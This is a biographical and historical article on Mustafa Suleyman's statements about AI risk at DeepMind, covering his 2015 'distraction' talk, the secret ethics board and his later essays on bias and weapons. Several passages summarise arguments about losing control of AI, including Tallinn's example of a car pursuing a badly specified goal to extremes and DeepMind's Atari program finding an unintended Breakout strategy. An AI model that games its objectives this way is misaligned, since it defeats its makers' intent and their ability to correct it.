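# Mustafa Suleyman's public statements on AI risk at DeepMind, 2014–2019

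## Suleyman, DeepMind and the argument over AI risk in 2014

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who founded DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, he ran the division that put its research to practical use. As one of the company's main public speakers on how AI might affect society, he called talk of AI wiping out humanity a distraction and pressed for more attention to bias, inequality and accountability. He left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google. Since his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, he has argued for containing powerful AI, and he now heads Microsoft AI.

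Suleyman's early remarks were part of an argument over AI risk that reached the general public in 2014, the year DeepMind's founders sold their company on unusual terms.

### The three founders

Suleyman came to AI from social work and public policy. He grew up in north London, where he met Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother. At 19 he dropped out of Oxford to help set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. He then worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London, and helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. At DeepMind he was chief product officer until the sale and head of applied AI after it. In the second post he was responsible for putting DeepMind's technology into a wide range of Google products, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a biography from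 those years. Suleyman writes on his own website that he also worked on healthcare, ethics and policy.

Suleyman's co-founders were scientists. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, ran the company and set its research agenda. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, Hodson traces the company's first public appearance to a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010 on how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis met at University College London, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Suleyman had no comparable research career, and dealt with the people who would use the technology or be affected by it.

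Suleyman later told audiences to worry about other things, but he had heard the more speculative arguments about AI risk at first hand. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on global risks, he recalled attending the 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, which he thought might have been the first proper meeting on AGI safety. The participants passed round a sheet of paper and each wrote down a date for AGI. He also said that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, visited DeepMind nearly every week for years.

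### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

DeepMind's stated goal from the start was AGI, meaning AI that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks that people can. No such system existed in 2014, when the company's best-known program was one that taught itself to play Atari video games. Superintelligence would go further than AGI and far exceed human ability across most tasks. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The book that did most to join these ideas together was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it.

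Legg had worried about the dangers of AI earlier than most people in his field. In 2011 he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that he ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would probably do so efficiently.

In a talk from about January 2015, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, explained why a machine might harm people even if nobody had built it to. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, published the talk. Tallinn said that computers do exactly what programmers tell them, but almost never what the programmers wanted. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone programs a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible. The passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police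 helicopters in pursuit. Adding a speed limit hardly helps, because the car still accelerates and brakes as hard as it can. When a goal leaves some quantity unconstrained, the system is likely to push that quantity to an extreme, which may be very bad for people. Tallinn concluded that developers must constrain a system's behaviour at the same pace as they increase its abilities. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

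The argument that this would be a catastrophe rather than a nuisance relies on a second step. An AGI could improve itself, the improved version could do the same job better, and people would soon face a machine too capable to correct. Hodson describes this "explosion" of machine intelligence as resting entirely on untested presumptions, which was fair given the evidence at the time. The car example doesn't depend on those presumptions, but on its own it shows only that a badly specified goal can make a car drive badly.

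Tallinn approached Hassabis after a conference talk in early 2011, invested in DeepMind and joined its board, partly so that he could talk about safety to anyone there who would listen. He and Luke Nosek, who represented the investment firm Founders Fund, pressed the founders on the subject, and Tallinn said the concerns did "resonate" with the team. He also remembered Hassabis showing him a video at lunch of the Atari program, which had learned to win at Breakout by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired the feat, but also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin.

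The two sides of the public argument met on BBC television on 2 October 2014, when *Newsnight* broadcast an interview with Hassabis and then a short debate between Bostrom and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. Bryson posted her own transcript as *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*. Bostrom granted that near-term progress in AI was good on the whole, but he worried about machines overtaking people in general intelligence. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2045 or 2050, depending on the group, with wide uncertainty either way. He said a machine of that kind would no longer be "just another tool".

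Bryson disputed the idea that AGI was a missing ingredient that would change everything. She argued that the most basic general intelligence is matching an action to a context, which animals already do. She also asked who would build a machine motivated to act against people's wishes, since people make these systems and would have to decide to hand over authorship of their actions. Bostrom answered that nobody really makes that decision. He said a worldwide agreement to slow down might be better, but he did not expect one because he thought the forces driving the research were irresistible.

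That exchange raised most of the issues in the later dispute. If people stay in control of AI, the pressing questions are what they choose to do with it, and to whom. Bryson's reassurance fails if competition takes that choice away from them, even though she is right that machines have only the motives people build or train into them. Suleyman's talk in June 2015 made clear that he sided with those who saw AI as a tool.

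### The warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates

Celebrities brought the argument to a much wider audience than philosophers had. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had by then likened AI research to "summoning the demon". Musk also posted and then deleted an online comment, which Business Insider's *Google* (2015) paraphrased as a warning that robots could start killing people within five years. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that he too was concerned about superintelligence.

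None of the three did AI research, and in public they said little about how AI might cause harm. But Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, which gave him a closer view of its work than most critics had.

In *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, a *Wall Street Journal* report of Suleyman's June 2015 talk, Mizroch (2015) traced the renewed anxiety about AI to DeepMind's success with Atari games and named all three men among those who had voiced concern over the past year. Suleyman named none of them in the remarks Mizroch quoted. He complained of a "narrative" that had come to dominate discussion of AI, so he was responding to a public mood more than to any particular argument, and certainly more than to Bostrom's book.

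Tallinn credited DeepMind with an instrumental part in organising the safety conference at which he spoke, and listed it among the signatories of an open letter calling for AI that is robust and beneficial as well as capable. But Hassabis also tried to calm the loudest critics. According to the 2016 article *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, he noted with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped warning of human extinction since the two of them met, and that Musk had received a similar talking-to. Hassabis's account of these conversations, which is only his side, suggests that DeepMind wanted the risks to be discussed more quietly.

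### The conditions of the sale to Google

When the founders sold DeepMind, they required Google to set up an ethics and safety board and to bar anyone from using DeepMind's AI work for military or intelligence purposes. Mizroch reported both conditions in 2015. Suleyman repeated the first in his 2023 interview, where he described the board as a step towards broader public oversight.

Within days of the news of the board, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction, and noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including one with US military contracts. In a profile of Hassabis later in 2014, which 9to5Google quoted, an *MIT Technology Review* writer took the board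 as a strong sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress towards a powerful new form of AI.

Hodson's article gives the fullest account of what the founders wanted. A person familiar with the deal told him that the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was created. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

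If Hodson's sources were right, Suleyman and his partners bargained hard in 2013 over who would govern a kind of machine that did not yet exist. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such machines were a distraction. But the clause also had the more ordinary purpose of keeping a much larger company from taking sole control of the founders' most valuable property, and Hodson tells the story largely as one about independence. The bargaining therefore does not prove that Suleyman shared Legg's fears.

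Accounts of the military condition differ in scope. In October 2014 the BBC's *Demis Hassabis* reported that Google had said it would not engage in military research, and that this commitment was one of the reasons Hassabis agreed to sell. Bryson, summarising the *Newsnight* interview that went with the article, recorded a narrower agreement not to give DeepMind's software to the US military. Mizroch's version covers any military use of DeepMind's work, and is the only one of the three that also covers intelligence. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) supports the broader military ban. When Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract barring Google from military use of the technology, Hassabis defended the change of policy without disputing the description.

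The condition on military use did not last. Perrigo wrote that by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported in February that Google had removed the ban on military use from its published AI principles. During Suleyman's years at DeepMind, however, he could point to both conditions as evidence that the founders took safety seriously.

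### The surviving evidence

Much of what Suleyman said in these years survives only in press reports of his talks. Reports such as Mizroch's quote him directly, but the reporter chose which sentences to quote and may have left out his qualifications. Several reports of the same talk are not necessarily independent. Business Insider, for example, took Suleyman's best-known remark on existential risk from *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters also disagreed on simpler matters, such as the price Google paid for DeepMind, which ranges from about $400 million in Mizroch's article to $600 million in Hodson's.

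Suleyman's own essays and lectures are better evidence of the views he wanted to present than of what he believed, because he wrote them as a senior employee of a Google company and had a reputation to protect. They are also somewhat hard to find, since the home page of his website lists no writing from before March 2023.

Official findings concern conduct, not opinions. When DeepMind later moved into healthcare, for example, the British information commissioner found that a partner hospital had broken the law in its handling of patient data. Readers can use such a finding to compare a company's statements about accountability with its projects, as long as they note whom the regulator faulted, which in this case was the hospital.

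Insiders' later accounts cover matters that no public document from the time does, but they are less reliable. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. When Suleyman gave his recollections in 2023, he was promoting a book about the dangers of AI and running a new AI company, and he presented himself as the lifelong "weirdo in the corner" who raised the alarm. That may well be true, but his statements from the time are better evidence of what he was warning about.

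No public statement by Suleyman on AI risk from 2014 has been found. The earliest one found is a short essay from January 2015 for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. In the essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long argued that everyone should think "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI. Because they signed it jointly, the essay does not show where Suleyman's view differed from Legg's.

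## The 2015 talk that called existential risk a distraction

### The Edge essay and the open letter

The three founders wrote their January 2015 Edge essay to correct over-optimism as much as fear. They wrote that ambitious AI research had come back into favour after years of doubt, and that some people now thought human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they replied. Long-standing technical problems remained, and solving them would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power. They saw a benefit in the delay, because it would give the field time to deal with "many subtle safety and ethical questions".

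A generation from 2015 runs to about 2040, slightly earlier than the median dates Bostrom had cited on *Newsnight* three months before, so the founders and Bostrom did not disagree much about timing. They differed mostly in emphasis. The founders linked the "doomsday images" in the media to Hollywood and did not discuss whether a machine might escape its makers' control. They also did not say who should use the intervening years, or how. A long wait makes AI safer only if somebody works on the safety questions during it, and Tallinn and others were asking for that work.

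In the same month, Suleyman signed a public request for such research, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Tallinn had mentioned in his talk. The letter's web page is dated 28 October 2015, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it for the institute on 11 January. On the same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted all three DeepMind founders among the first signatories. The version printed in *AI Magazine* that December, *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), lists Suleyman eighth of ten authors.

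The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and asked for more research to achieve this, but they did not mention extinction or superintelligence. That omission helps explain why Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed the same letter as Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Suleyman's signature is therefore good evidence that he considered control of AI a serious research problem five months before his London talk, but it doesn't tell us much about his views on human extinction.

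### The conference on 5 June 2015

News outlets disagreed about whose event Suleyman spoke at. Business Insider placed him at "Bloomberg's AI2015 conference", as did *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* (Allen, 2015), an article on the technology site eTeknix that retold the *Wall Street Journal*'s story. The consumer news site Consumerist named Playfair Capital, a London investment firm, as the host. Both descriptions are partly right. *Machine Intelligence 2015 hosted by Playfair Capital at Bloomberg* (Housley, 2015) was written shortly before the event by one of its speakers, whose company Playfair had invested in. Playfair organised the conference, called "Machine Intelligence 2015", for Friday 5 June, and Bloomberg provided the venue and planned to stream it.

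The Kurzweil Library's *Artificial Intelligence Showcase* (2015) preserves Playfair's programme. The programme is almost certainly for the same event, since it shares a paragraph of description with Housley's post and lists Housley as a speaker. The organisers gave the morning to technology and the afternoon to business and society, "from technological unemployment to singularity". The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Tallinn, who had sat on DeepMind's board and could explain the danger without referring to films, was also due to speak at the conference where Suleyman complained about the Terminator.

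According to Business Insider, Suleyman stressed that DeepMind's purpose was to improve Google's existing services. He showed a slide that described AI as "hugely powerful" but under human control, then spent several minutes showing pictures of impending natural disasters, which he considered a more urgent worry. He also said that people had stopped lamenting the failure of AI and started lamenting its success. The press presented this remark as his own, but the founders had credited it to Norvig in their Edge essay.

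### Differences between the press reports

Most of what the public read came from one journalist, Mizroch, whose *Wall Street Journal* report included a long quotation on existential risk. Business Insider, eTeknix and Consumerist all reprinted the quotation, so they don't independently confirm it. In it, Suleyman said existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had completely overshadowed the debate. He described AI as a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", like a washing machine or a tractor.

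The *Guardian* reports the key phrase differently, with people controlling AI "within its limits". In the *Journal*'s wording, the makers hold the system back, which amounts to a commitment about how they will behave. The *Guardian*'s wording could mean only that AI, like every tool, has limits. The *Journal*'s version fits better with Business Insider's summary, in which Suleyman explained that AI comes with limits and controls to stop it doing harm. This is only weak evidence for the *Journal*'s version, because Business Insider was also reading the *Journal*. An audience member, Rodolfo Rosini, streamed at least part of the talk on the video service Periscope, and a recording would settle the question.

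It is less clear what Suleyman called "preposterous." In the one full sentence that contains the word, he said it was "really quite preposterous" to spend time now on consciousness and robot rights. Both newspapers also applied the word to the threat from AI itself, and the sites that copied the *Journal* made this the main story. Consumerist reported that he called the idea of robots rising up to kill everyone preposterous. He may have used the word twice. But the two subjects are separate, because Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine pursue a goal competently, whether or not it feels anything. A person could find talk of robot rights absurd in 2015 and still worry about control. It is safer to hold Suleyman to the word "distraction," which comes from a complete sentence about existential risk.

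### The arguments for calling it a distraction

Suleyman's comparison with washing machines and tractors is sensible as a rule for engineers: build systems with limits, and keep a person in charge. Bryson had argued along similar lines on *Newsnight*. The comparison is much weaker as a forecast. A washing machine runs through steps that its maker chose, whereas DeepMind's Atari program worked out its own way to win, including the Breakout trick that reminded Tallinn of a disaster in miniature. The founders had called their Edge essay "General Purpose Learning Machines", and nobody can list in advance everything such a machine might learn to do. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Suleyman did not explain how DeepMind would limit the capabilities of a system it promoted for having few fixed limits. His comparison holds only if engineers can limit such a system, which Tallinn and Bostrom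 doubted.

His stronger argument was that current systems were too hard to build for anyone to fear them running away. People who worked on machine learning in 2015 knew how much effort it took to get a program to do one thing well, and an audience that had just been reading about killer robots needed to hear it. But Bostrom was talking about machines several decades off. The difficulty of building something is also little evidence that it will be easy to control afterwards. Nuclear weapons, which Suleyman brought up himself, were extremely hard to build, and that did not make them easy to control.

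Whether debate about extinction is a distraction depends on how people divide their attention. If every hour spent on extinction comes out of the time available for bias or privacy, a loud debate about it does harm even when its participants are right. Suleyman's surviving remarks include no measure of this trade-off, and the January letter is evidence against it, since researchers with both kinds of concern had signed a single programme. But newspapers have less room than research fields, and the coverage of his own talk somewhat supports him. Business Insider put the destruction of humanity in its headline and gave a few lines to the several minutes he spent on natural disasters, while Consumerist ended with a joke about the Terminator.

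Yet Suleyman himself contributed to that imbalance. His complaint about the Terminator and "perverted women robots" was easy to quote, but in the quoted remarks he never spelled out the "core ethics and safety issues" that the public was neglecting. His charge is also harder to interpret because he listed safety among the neglected subjects. Keeping a very capable system under control is ordinarily considered a safety issue, so he must have been separating practical safety work from speculation about doom, though he never said where he drew the line.

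The same complaint became standard in later debates. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, treats the "Distraction Argument" as one of three main objections to concern about existential risk. It gives examples from 2023 onwards, including from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and notes that scholars had hardly ever set out the sceptical position rigorously. Suleyman made the argument in 2015 and repeated it in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which Fortune (2023) reported on.

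Suleyman's remaining argument was that machine learning could help with shortages of clean water and food, climate change and income inequality. The founders had written in January of using AI on "some of our toughest global challenges", so this was already an established part of the company's message. These potential benefits are a reason to consider the harm any delay would do, but they don't show that the risk is small, and much of the benefit might come from specialised systems that people are in no danger of losing control of. In June 2015 the benefits were also largely a promise, from a company best known for AI that played Atari games and, by Suleyman's own account, working on Google's products.

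### Slowing down if control is in doubt

One of Suleyman's remarks in the talk does not fit the headlines at all. He said that if people were afraid of losing control of AI, they should slow down, as they had with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. He accepted that loss of control, which is not a concern with washing machines, was a possibility worth planning for, and he named a remedy that would set his own company back considerably.

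The remark also puts Suleyman closer to Bostrom than their reputations suggest. Bostrom had told *Newsnight* that a worldwide agreement to slow down might be better, but that he did not expect one. Suleyman seemed to think that societies could slow down because they had done so before. His two examples support him unevenly. In the mid-1970s, biologists agreed to pause certain genetic engineering experiments until they had written safety rules, and most kept to the agreement. Governments used treaties and inspections to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had built enormous arsenals. A company racing its rivals is more like those two governments than like the biologists.

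Suleyman did not say what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it. Even so, a fair reading of the talk has to include the condition. He was saying that control was achievable and that restraint was the right response if it was not, which is a more moderate position than calling the danger imaginary. He took a similar position in 2023, when he told Axios that he would "rather we act too early" (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023).

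### The secret membership of the ethics board

The audience had reason to ask whom Suleyman meant by the "we" who would control and limit AI. Google had agreed to an ethics and safety board as a condition of the 2014 sale but had never named its members. Asked about this after his talk, Suleyman said, "We will make it public in due course."

He was franker when pressed. Allen reports that someone asked why Google kept the board so secret, and Suleyman answered that he had said the same to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. "I completely agree," he said. He said that Google was fundamentally still a corporation and that everyone needed to think about the question, and added that DeepMind did not intend to work on such matters alone. Nature World News (2016) has a sharper question, about what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without any oversight. The site is not a strong source,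 because it mixes up answers from different years, but its version makes better sense of the reply. Suleyman's remark about Google being a corporation responds to a challenge to its authority, but hardly explains why the members' names were secret.

In either version, a senior Google employee had publicly agreed with his employer's critics and said that he had raised the matter with its co-founder. But in December 2016, at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference in London, Suleyman again refused to name the board's members. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which gets his job title wrong, reports that he put general AI 20 years or more away and said the risks the board was meant to address were also decades off. According to Nature World News, he had earlier called the board just "one component of the whole apparatus" and said that Google was building a team of academics, economists, lawyers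 and policy researchers, although only three or four people were working on it so far.

That answer is weaker than the one he gave in 2015. If the board had nothing urgent to decide, Google could have named its members at little risk, and outsiders would have had 20 years to judge whether they were suitable. A distant threat may explain why a board seldom meets, but not why its membership is secret. The refusal is more striking because Suleyman was open elsewhere. By then, DeepMind had named outside reviewers for its health work and had published a photograph of him in New York at the September 2016 launch of the Partnership on AI, a body that five large technology companies set up to agree on good practice (DeepMind, 2016). In March 2019, when Google named the eight members of a different panel, Shead (2019) pointed out in the *Forbes* article *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that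 the earlier board was still a mystery.

### The SpaceX meeting and the talks with Google

A possible reason for the silence emerged in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind centred on Hassabis. The book describes a meeting of the company's AGI safety board in August 2015, two months after Suleyman had called existential risk a distraction. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests and heard DeepMind's plans at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. By the end of the year Musk had helped to found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. The board was meant to bring the people most concerned about AGI together around one project, but some of them became competitors, and DeepMind then had no working board whose members it could be proud to name.

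In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis felt that his guests had used what they heard to "double-cross him". But emails later released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Musk had already committed to a rival laboratory before the SpaceX meeting. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, sets out plans for the laboratory, and Musk replies "Agree on all" on 24 June 2015. Musk may have learned something useful at the meeting, but he did not get the idea for a rival there.

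Mallaby reports that from 2015 to 2018, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google and its new parent company, Alphabet, over a replacement. One plan was for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent people. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of at least two independent members to defeat the other. This would have partly answered the question Suleyman was asked in June 2015, since a corporation would no longer have had the last word. It would also have given DeepMind much more freedom from its owner. Both motives probably mattered, and the board's design does not show which mattered more to Suleyman.

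*Book review*, a long LessWrong post assessing Mallaby's book, concludes from it that Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but lacked the political skill to get his way. If that is correct, he spent years working privately on the governance of a technology whose dangers he played down on stage. He may have been more worried than he let on, since a Google executive could not easily say so. Or he may have cared chiefly about who would hold power over AI, and seen the board more as a check on companies than as a defence against runaway machines. The second explanation fits his words about Google being a corporation, and does not require assuming that he hid his views. Even on that explanation, he thought AGI serious enough to deserve its own institution, so "distraction" is best read as a complaint about the public debate, not a description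 of how DeepMind's leaders spent their time.

Mallaby's account cannot settle what Suleyman believed in June 2015. It relies heavily on interviews from about a decade later, including more than thirty hours with Hassabis alone, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). By then Hassabis and Suleyman were running AI at competing companies, and both had good reason to recall themselves as early champions of safety. Their memories are better evidence that meetings and proposals took place than of motives, particularly where other sources agree. One source that does is Hodson's 2019 account of the founders' struggle for independence, which appeared well before Mallaby's book.

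The *Wall Street Journal* confirmed the outcome in 2021, two years after Suleyman left DeepMind. In *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) summarised its report for the financial site Invezz. DeepMind's managers had asked for more independence, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks that April. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

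## Essays and speeches on bias, fairness and accountability, 2016–2018

When Suleyman complained in June 2015, he did not say what people should worry about instead of extinction. Over the next three years he named other concerns, starting with jobs and biased software, and ended by asking the United Nations for new rights and a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Jobs, control and biased software

Suleyman was mostly reassuring about jobs. In October 2016 he told an O'Reilly Media conference in San Francisco that large-scale replacement of workers was "many decades away", a forecast he has since dropped. Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won’t Kill Jobs*, reported that Suleyman had seen no evidence so far that AI was affecting employment, though he thought people should pay attention as the technology matured. He recommended using AI to help workers instead of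 replacing them, but did not say what would lead employers to choose that.

In the same talk he said that Google always kept "a human in the loop" and had techniques for deploying AI safely, but he did not describe them. He mentioned software that reduced the energy Google used to cool its data centres. By September 2018 he was praising a version that managed the cooling autonomously. Staff could still take over, but they no longer had to approve each adjustment, which is weaker control than his 2016 phrase suggests.

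At the Disrupt conference that December, Suleyman spoke about algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness to some groups in a system's outputs. Brown's *A.I. Will Allow Us to Evolve as a Species* quotes him as saying that people are "destined to project our biases" into technical systems. He said that designers who don't think about this will build in their prejudices without noticing. He proposed designing consciously and openly, and hoped that people could use technology to shed some of their biases.

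Suleyman's explanation covers only part of the problem. Brown's own example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within hours of its release. Users had fed it abusive material, which Microsoft had not prepared for; its designers had not built in their own prejudices. Other systems learn bias from records of past discrimination, whatever their designers believe. Suleyman offered a better remedy for such cases on 23 May 2018, when he told a Bloomberg conference in Paris that Silicon Valley had to stop "tossing half-baked things over the fence". According to the Daily Herald's *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*, he wanted companies to work out how people might misuse a product before releasing it. He also wanted governments to create "sandboxes", contained settings or data sets in which developers could try out algorithms.

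### The incentives of technology companies

In the autumn of 2017 Suleyman widened his criticism from software to the companies that make it. He wrote a guest issue of the newsletter Exponential View, and an excerpt appeared as *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?* (azeem and Suleyman, 2017). The harms he named were unequal access to AI's benefits and unintended damage from well-meant products, such as classroom devices that monitor pupils' brainwaves. He blamed an industry that employed too few women and minorities and that measured its success by valuations, revenue and numbers of active users. He wanted society to work out how to "justly use, govern and control these systems". In June 2015 the "we" who controlled AI had apparently been its makers, but he now wrote of "we, as a society", which makes the companies themselves subject to control.

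He organised the argument better that November in an essay for the *Financial Times*, "Harnessing technology to challenge inequality". A Chinese technology site reprinted the English text in *DeepMind 联合创始人 Mustafa 谈 AI 能否带来平等* (杨, 2017). He wrote that the people who build technology are richer and less diverse than the people who use it, and that Silicon Valley salaries were twice the median for the rest of the United States. He also wrote that outsiders cannot see how algorithms work or what companies do with data. He cited Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had publicised the failures of facial recognition on darker skin, as an example of useful outside work. He argued that investors reward growth, so founders have little time for wider social effects or for critics. He asked for more diverse companies, new organisations to explain algorithms, more openness about data, and "new incentive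 structures".

The point about incentives is the strongest because it explains how well-meaning people come to build harmful products, but his remedy for it is the vaguest. He did not say who would change the incentives, or whether through taxes, law or company ownership. In Exponential View he had recommended an article that called on businesses for "concrete proposals" on executives' incentives, but he made none himself. He did not mention the legal structures that DeepMind was then discussing with Google, which would have been a concrete proposal.

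In January 2018 he returned to the subject in a *Wired* essay, *DeepMind’s Mustafa Suleyman*, warning that AI could worsen economic inequality and entrench discrimination. He traced the danger to a habit of replacing "complex value judgments" with simple numbers, such as counting likes because that is easier than understanding what being liked does to a person's self-esteem. He wanted more research, partnerships between technologists and activists, and ways for the public to take part directly in decisions. He admitted that this last request was radical for an industry that preferred to settle problems by itself. He also predicted that the "ethics, safety and societal impact" of AI would become one of the year's most pressing fields of study. As in 2015, he included safety but did not discuss losing control of a very capable system.

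The essays overlap considerably, so a count of Suleyman's publications overstates the range of his arguments. In the *Financial Times*, at the United Nations and in *The Economist*, he contrasted personalised soda drinks with the half a billion people who lack clean water, and he had already mentioned the drinks in Exponential View. Recordings of several of his talks also survive. The RSA (2017), a London society for social improvement, announced that he would argue in its President's Lecture that November for "up-ending the processes" by which companies develop technology. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Morality in the 21st Century* records that he discussed the moral questions around AI with Rabbi Jonathan Sacks on BBC Radio 4 in September 2018, in a series for which Sacks also interviewed Bostrom.

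### The call for a ban on autonomous weapons

Suleyman was most specific about weapons. In August 2017 he and Musk were among 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed an open letter to the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The founders warned of a third revolution in warfare and urged governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

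Nine months later, in Paris, Suleyman called Musk's predictions about AI destroying humanity "far-fetched to say the least" and a distraction from more ordinary dangers. This was consistent with signing the letter, because people can misuse an autonomous weapon without losing control of it. The Daily Herald reports him naming a mild example of these ordinary dangers, navigation apps that send traffic down roads too small for it, but his essays contained far more serious ones.

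He also said in Paris that DeepMind still held to the assurance it received in 2014 that nobody would use its technology for weapons or surveillance. By then, Google had begun helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone imagery, and thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against the work. In the reported remarks, Suleyman defended DeepMind's position without criticising Google's.

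Suleyman went further than the founders' letter in a speech in New York on 11 June 2018. He was speaking at a high-level United Nations meeting on financing the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment. In the text of the speech, he called for reworking the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover digital rights. He suggested adding "binding principles to ban unethical uses like lethal autonomous weapons", and called this "an urgent priority". He warned of the loss of individual rights in a race for technological advantage, and blamed an industry out of step with society and drawn to short-term profit.

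Suleyman published a shorter version of the speech in *The Economist* as *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress*, with a note giving the speech's date and occasion. The copy on his website dates the essay 20 September (Suleyman, 2018). The speech and essay share much of their wording, including the diagnosis and the proposal on digital rights, but differ on several points of substance.

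| Subject | United Nations speech, June 2018 | *Economist* essay, September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A ban is "an urgent priority" | No mention |
| Oversight of AI | "Real-time forms of representative oversight" | More ambitious governance, with no form given |
| Threats to rights | Facial recognition in drones, biased predictive policing, AI in weaponry | Facial recognition in drones, biased predictive policing |
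| Data-centre cooling | 40% less energy used for cooling | Savings of around 30%, from an autonomous system |
| Eye disease | DeepMind's results "will revolutionise" treatment and save billions of dollars | The work "may revolutionise" treatment and could save millions of pounds, after clinical trials |

The essay in *The Economist* makes more cautious claims about what AI can do and weaker demands about who should control it. It omits the most specific requests Suleyman made of governments in these years. The reason for the changes is unknown.

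Even in the speech, the requests were incomplete. The Universal Declaration is a statement of principle that does not bind states by itself, so a ban would also need a treaty or national laws. Suleyman did not say who would sit on a representative oversight body, or whether it could stop a company from releasing a product. His demand for a ban also did not make much impression on the organisers. The United Nations' *Summary Report* (2018) includes his idea of digital rights, without naming him, but mentions AI in weaponry only as an example of what new systems of governance would have to deal with.

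### Ethics bodies and Sloane's objection

Suleyman supported new institutions as well as calling for them. He told the Disrupt audience in December 2016 that the Partnership on AI had invited as many independent members as company representatives to join its governing board. In *Wired* he wrote that the Partnership would let activists and technologists take part "on an equal footing", and named the American Civil Liberties Union as a member. Equal numbers on the board would stop the companies from outvoting everyone else. But the Partnership could only recommend good practice, so it could not have made Google or Facebook change a product, even if activists had controlled the board.

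DeepMind's research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, had a similar limit, since its launch announcement did not mention any power over DeepMind's products. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) announced the unit on 3 October 2017 with two aims: showing engineers how to apply ethics in their work, and preparing the public to foresee and steer AI's effects. Independent fellows would advise it. Its starting point was that all uses of AI should stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase close to Suleyman's language of 2015. The announcement also shares phrases with the essays Suleyman published in the following weeks, such as the claim that technology is not "value neutral", so those essays express a company position as well as a personal one.

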